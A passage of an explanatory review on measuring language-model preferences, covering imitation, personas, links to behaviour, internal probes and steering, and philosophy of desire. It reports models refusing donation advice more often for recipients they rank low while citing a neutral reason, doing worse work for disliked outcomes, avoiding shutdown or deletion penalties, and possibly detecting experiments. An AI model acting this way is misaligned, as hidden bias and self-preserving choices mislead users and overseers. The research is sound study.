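The rate of cycles also depends on which items are compared. Most random triples from the list in *Utility Engineering* are easy to order, while two pedestrians, or two wrongs of similar severity, are much closer in value. To measure this effect, a tester could sort the triples by the gaps between their fitted utilities and report the rate of cycles separately for the closest ones.

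## Telling a held preference from an imitated one

A language model's choices can fit one ranking perfectly even when it is imitating someone. When Mazeika and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B simulate more than 30 politicians and party averages, the resulting utilities separated clearly into left and right. These utilities don't show what Llama prefers when it isn't playing a role, or whether it has preferences at all.

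"Imitation" can mean that the model gives the answer most people would give, that it plays a character, or that it recognises a famous test question and repeats what it has read about that question. These three kinds of imitation predict different results.

| What the model imitates | What should happen | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The typical human answer | Its choices match people's, including their mistakes | Its choices differ from people's in a consistent direction |
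| A character | Its choices change when the prompt introduces a new character | The same ranking appears under every character |
| A known answer to a known question | Its choices change when the story changes but the structure stays the same | It answers new questions as it answers famous ones |

### Giving the typical human answer

A model trained on human writing has learned a lot about what people choose, so it could answer by predicting their choices. If 70% of people would take a sure sum over a gamble, the model might copy the spread of human answers by taking the sum in 70% of calls, or copy the majority by taking it in every call. A tester who compares only the percentages would miss the imitation in the second case.

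Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, tested whether models just repeat popular taste. They had eight models choose between pairs from a list of 200 films, some admired by critics, some successful at the box office, and some both. The models chose films with only critical acclaim over films with only commercial success 66% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. The acclaimed films had a median of about 26,000 user votes on IMDb, compared with 313,000 for the commercial ones, so the models were not just naming the films people mention most.

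The models' choices still followed human opinion closely. A film's IMDb user rating was the strongest single predictor of its score, and critical acclaim predicted a higher score even after the researchers accounted for ratings and votes. The models seem to have learned how highly people rate a film and to give critics' opinions extra weight.

These models presumably learned about the films by reading about them, but that doesn't make their rankings imitations. A person who learned to like films from critics can still have their own taste. To find out whether a model ranks the films itself or predicts what someone else would say, a tester could ask it separately which film in each pair critics would choose and which the public would choose, then look at the pairs where the model's own choice differs from both. If there are almost no such pairs, the test can't distinguish taste from prediction.

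The wording of the question made a large difference. Rankings from asking which film the model preferred, liked more or found closer to its taste correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.88 on average. Their average correlation with rankings from asking which film to recommend to a general audience was only 0.26 to 0.31. These answers don't contradict each other, since someone can love a slow art film and recommend a comedy. But a model can produce at least two very different rankings of the same films, depending on the question. Jee and Shaw make no claim about what goes on inside the models.

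Models' choices about time are harder to explain as imitation of the typical person. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer and colleagues compared models with people on a standard questionnaire about choosing between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones. With a discount rate k, a reward delayed by t days is worth its original value divided by 1 + kt. For people, k was about 0.013, so a reward lost half its value after about 77 days. For the models, k was below 0.005, so the same loss took more than 200 days. Most of the models Cheung and colleagues tested also had a stronger bias than people towards answering "no" in moral dilemmas.

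These results suggest that the models aren't imitating what people do, but they may be imitating what people advise. Financial advice usually recommends patience, and a model that repeats it will look more patient than the people who receive it. Anyone who claims that a model copies "the human answer" should therefore specify which people gave that answer and what question they were answering.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities became more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training data is the cause. The utilities would converge whether every model was predicting the same typical person or each had acquired its own preferences from the same data.

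### Playing a character

Preferences that belong to a character should change when the character does, and Gilg and colleagues found that they do. They measured the task preferences of Google's Gemma 3 27B as it played each of seven characters, including its default Assistant and an evil persona. The evil persona's utilities correlated at −0.15 with the Assistant's, so one's preferences barely predicted the other's. Even a short instruction such as "you adore cheese" shifted the model's choices on tasks involving cheese.

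Not all preferences change so easily. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lee and colleagues in which models' values stayed stable under many persona prompts. The strength of the prompt may explain part of the difference. An instruction to be evil is directly about what the model should value, while a prompt that gives it an age or a job may not be.

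On one view of language models, a single agent with its own preferences is behind every character the model plays, just as an actor who plays a miser still has their own attitude to money. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stayed the same under all the personas and found no clear evidence of any. This is only weak evidence that no such agent exists, because they used simple statistical tools and mostly tested personas created by prompts.

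The default Assistant is a harder case than a simulated politician. A model plays the politician only when someone asks it to, but developers train it to play the Assistant in almost every conversation. If the Assistant always prefers harmless tasks, a user can rely on that preference whether it belongs to the model or to the character. The difference matters when a prompt or further training replaces the character.

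### Recognising the question

A model may have been trained on a test question and its published results. It could then repeat the usual human answer or give the textbook rational answer, so recognition can make it look either more or less human. The best sign of recognition is an answer that changes when the familiar story is replaced. Recognition may explain why GPT-4.1's framing effect persisted mainly in the famous disease problem.

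In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck tried to avoid familiar questions by inventing trade-offs specific to AI systems. The model plays a game in which it picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brings a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10, such as reduced computing power, shutdown or deletion. In a sixth, picking 2 earns free time. Eight models played each version 50 times at each level. The researchers found a coherent trade-off in only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and version (10.4%) and no trade-off in 26.

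These figures probably make the models look less coherent than they were. A model that always takes three points may value points more than free time, which is a coherent preference, but the researchers classified such a model as showing no trade-off. To count as coherent, a model's share of one answer also had to move in a single direction across all 11 levels. With 50 answers per level, chance can break that pattern. In the deletion version, GPT-4o always took the points at some levels and never took them at others, yet the researchers classified its trade-off as weak.

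Some results suggest that models were reacting to words. The curve fitted to GPT-4o's answers about shutdown implies that it took the three points only about 10% of the time at level 0, where there was no possibility of a shutdown, so merely mentioning shutdown seems to have been enough to make it usually give up the points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the size of the risk, and gave up the points only when the chance of deletion reached about 50%.

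New scenarios don't rule out the other kinds of imitation. Stories about computers that fear deletion are common, and a model that avoids deletion may be imitating the AI characters in them. The number 3 also always carried the penalty, so a bias against answering 3 would look like avoidance of the penalty. A tester could check this by moving the penalty to another number and giving that number the most points.

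Models may also recognise that they are in an experiment even if they haven't seen the particular question before. Slama and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their own study but don't know how it would affect the results.

### Constructed preferences

Consistency is neither enough to establish a held preference nor necessary for one. A model simulating a politician can give consistent answers, and people with real preferences often give inconsistent ones. Many people choose one of two bets but put a higher price on the other, and psychologists do not conclude that they have no preferences.

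As Slovic argues, people often construct a preference in response to a question instead of looking up a stored value. Such preferences can shift to support a decision the person is making, then shift back, sometimes within 15 minutes.

A constructed preference can still be the person's own. Someone choosing between two jobs may have no existing ranking of jobs, but they care about pay, free time and the commute. They build the preference out of these concerns, and the question affects how much weight they give each one.

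The same account could apply to a model, which works out its answer afresh in each call. Small differences in the prompt could change the weighting, which would explain why some models' answers fit a mixture of rankings better than a single one.

A tester can change relevant facts to see whether a model constructs its preference from them or repeats a memorised answer. Suppose a model slightly prefers a car to $3,000. The tester adds in one version that the car needs $2,000 of repairs, and in another that the owner lives in a city where parking is expensive. A model that constructs its preference should move towards the money both times, and should move further when the costs are higher. A model that repeats a memorised answer should hardly move. However, a model that imitates a sensible adviser would also pass, because a good imitation has to take the same facts into account.

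### Do stated preferences predict behaviour?

If a preference is more than a way of answering questions, it should affect what the model does when nobody asks about it. Slama and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, looked for such effects in five unnamed leading models. They first measured each model's preferences among 72 possible donation recipients by asking about every pair. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients in a single reply, and these rankings correlated with the pairwise ones at 0.91 to 0.92.

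In separate calls, a user then asked the models which of two recipients to donate to. The models' advice correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided $100,000 among 36 recipients, their allocations correlated with their preferences at 0.80 to 0.91. The models also refused more often when the user asked about recipients that the models ranked low.

Even the reasons for refusing varied with the ranking. For three of the models, the stated reason was that donating is a personal decision in 96% to 99% of refusals when the recipient was from the top quarter, but in only 51% to 61% when the recipient was from the bottom quarter. A user who saw only one refusal could not tell that the model's ranking had influenced it.

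Each question was asked in a separate call, so the model could not have been trying to match its earlier answers. But asking which recipient a user should donate to is very similar to asking which one the model prefers. When the model advised users on pairs of recipients, its advice agreed with its pairwise preferences more closely than its direct ranking did. A model that had only learned to associate some names with approval would produce the same result, and Slama and colleagues consider learned associations the likely explanation.

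Performance on an unrelated task is a stronger test of whether a model holds a preference. Five models answered yes-or-no questions about short texts for a user who would donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when the money would go to a recipient they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear effect. The differences were tiny. One of the first two models answered 88.9% of questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred.

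On longer tasks that required tools such as web search, the researchers found no effect in any model. They tested only ten recipients with five runs per task, so they could easily have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum throughout, which leaves open whether a model that thinks before it acts would take its preferences into account.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* gives a more precise estimate for writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman told seven models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant summary, incident report or translation won a competition. Three other models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. The table shows how often the text from the first condition won, excluding ties.

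| Comparison | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7% to 53.6% |
| Told to make a great effort or not | 76.8% | 71.8% to 81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1% to 65.7% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7% to 45.3% |

The models could clearly write better when told to, and the judges detected the difference. The prospect of an outcome the models preferred had little or no effect on how well they wrote. In *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, Ackerman adds that the result was the same with reasoning on or off, and that even an offer to save 1,000 human lives did not improve the writing.

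A reader of the post objected that the models could probably detect that the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the quality of the writing, and that the models' written reasoning rarely contained any suspicion. This is a good answer to the claim that models ignore everything in such prompts, but a model might react to a mention of bioweapons even in a scenario it detects is fake.

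The results also fit a model that has preferences but doesn't let them affect its work. A good translator produces the same translation whether the client supports pandas or elephants, and developers train models to be helpful in much the same way. Slama and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the small effects in their own study. The post also reports that models seemed to do worse work when the prize was a policy they ranked very low. Strong dislikes may therefore affect their work even though likes don't, so the post goes too far in treating the preferences as having no influence on behaviour.

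*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to choose the tasks they had rated as more motivating, and that higher ratings went with greater effort and better performance. Prompts designed to demotivate a model lowered its ratings and its performance. Ackerman points out that this study compared different tasks, while the competition kept the task the same and varied only the outcome. A model that rates a task as motivating may be predicting that it will do the task well. The demotivating prompts avoid that problem, but they may work as instructions to make less effort, like the competition's instructions to try harder.

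A model's decisions sometimes reveal a pattern that the model can't describe. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* used models' decisions in four areas of medical diagnosis to infer how heavily they weighed different errors. Many models were fairly consistent, but they had significant weaknesses in reporting these weights and in adopting different ones when a user specified them. A tester who wants to predict a model's diagnoses should therefore rely on its earlier diagnoses rather than its stated values.

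### Signals inside the model

Researchers can also look for preferences in a model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from the model's activity as it processed a description of that outcome. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the model's answers. But the probes might be detecting only the subject of the outcome, such as money or disease.

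To address this problem, Gilg and colleagues had Gemma and a larger Qwen model choose between tasks from a pool of 6,000, and trained probes to predict each task's utility. The predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and the correlations stayed above 0.8 for subjects absent from the training data. A comparison probe, trained on the output of a separate model that represents the content of texts, predicted the utilities less well.

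The two kinds of probe also responded differently to a change of character. Under the default Assistant, both scored harmless tasks above harmful ones. When Gemma played the evil persona, its own probe scored the harmful tasks higher, but the probe based on text content still scored the harmless ones higher. Gemma's own probe therefore seems to detect how the current character evaluates a task, not only what the task is about.

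To test whether this signal affects choices, the researchers used steering, adding the signal while Gemma read one task and subtracting it while Gemma read the other. Depending on the strength and direction of the change, Gemma chose the boosted task between 1% and 99% of the time. A random change of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence that Gemma evaluates the options and that the evaluation influences its choice.

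The signal is much weaker evidence about whose evaluation it reflects. The researchers found it in the Assistant, but it also steered the choices of every other persona they tried. When they increased it during open-ended conversation, an evil persona became more evil. A convincing performance may require the model to evaluate options from the character's point of view, so finding an evaluation inside the model doesn't rule out role-play.

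The characters also share only part of this mechanism. The Assistant's probe predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation. In the larger Qwen model, a probe trained on the default Assistant was useless for a version further trained to be a sadist, and steering did not produce the effect seen in Gemma. The characters may be more separate in larger models.

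Rios-Sialer and colleagues looked for the source of preferences about time in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Four methods pointed to the middle and upper layers. Steering at one of these layers more than tripled the odds of the model favouring a long-term answer over a short-term one. But the same model nearly always took the first option when the prompt set a deadline of a few years. A preference can therefore have an identifiable source inside a model and still be overridden by the order of the options.

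The timing of the signal is consistent with the model either constructing its preferences or storing them. At the end of the user's message, the internal activity for short-term and long-term choices overlapped heavily. A few tokens later, just before the reply, the two were clearly separate. This change could reflect the model constructing a preference, but a model with a stored preference would also have to turn it into an answer at some point.

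A probe may work best at a different layer from the one where the model makes its choice. In this model, probes were most accurate at layer 26, while steering worked best between layers 19 and 22. The same region also contained information about how reliable a chain of reasoning was, which is unrelated to time. A tester who finds a preference with a probe should therefore check that changing the signal also changes the choice.

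### What counts as having a preference?

Philosophers disagree about whether evidence of this kind could ever show that a model has preferences. Interpretivists hold that a system has a desire if ascribing that desire to it makes sense of its behaviour. Chalmers adopts a more cautious version of this view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that people who use language models are talking to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that he defines these terms as interpretivists define belief and desire, but that he leaves open whether quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires are real beliefs and desires.

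Ascribing beliefs and desires to a model is useful only if it helps predict the model's behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that ascribed beliefs predict the behaviour of highly capable models, though not necessarily that of early ones. It adds that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that the models believe anything. The evidence for desires is more mixed. Ascribing a preference for one charity over another predicts a model's advice very well, but doesn't predict that the model will work harder to benefit that charity.

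Chalmers also argues that a quasi-agent is tied to a single thread of conversation. Twenty stateless calls are 20 separate threads, so if 12 choose the car and 8 choose the money, the split may be a disagreement among 20 quasi-agents rather than noise in the preferences of one. A tester who accepts this view should also ask the question several times within one conversation, although the earlier answers may influence the later ones.

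*AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that many theories of desire imply that language agents can have desires. A language agent is a program that uses a language model to make plans and stores its goals and observations as text. Some theories require only the right dispositions to act. Others require internal states that represent a goal and help cause behaviour, and the stored text could serve as such states. The argument is harder to apply to a model that answers "A" or "B" in a single call, because it has no stored goals to act on. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein find good support for the claim that language models themselves have internal representations, but regard the evidence about their dispositions to act as inconclusive.

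Other philosophers focus on the characters that models play. On one view, these characters are illusions, so there is nobody to have a preference. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues instead that characters are real and emerge as the user and the model try to predict each other. If so, a preference expressed while playing a character can still be held, because it belongs to the character. A simulated politician would then have preferences for as long as the simulation lasted, but they would not be the real politician's.

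Sceptics deny that real desires lie behind a model's answers. According to *Desire homuncularism*, language models have rich models of the world, but their goals may be as thin as a thermostat's. It quotes the philosopher Keith Frankish, who describes such systems as "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they know a great deal but want nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that models lack the intentions their words would need to mean anything. If so, a model that answers "I prefer the car" has not reported a preference.

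For many practical purposes, a tester doesn't need to settle this dispute. A charity that wants to know whether a model will recommend it needs an accurate ranking, whether the model holds that ranking or plays a character who does. The dispute matters much more for AI welfare. Gilg and colleagues suggest that only a being with broadly consistent preferences can have a life that goes well or badly, which would make personas better candidates for welfare than the models that produce them. If they are right, a tester who studies welfare should measure consistency separately for each persona, because averaging over several could hide each one's stable preferences.
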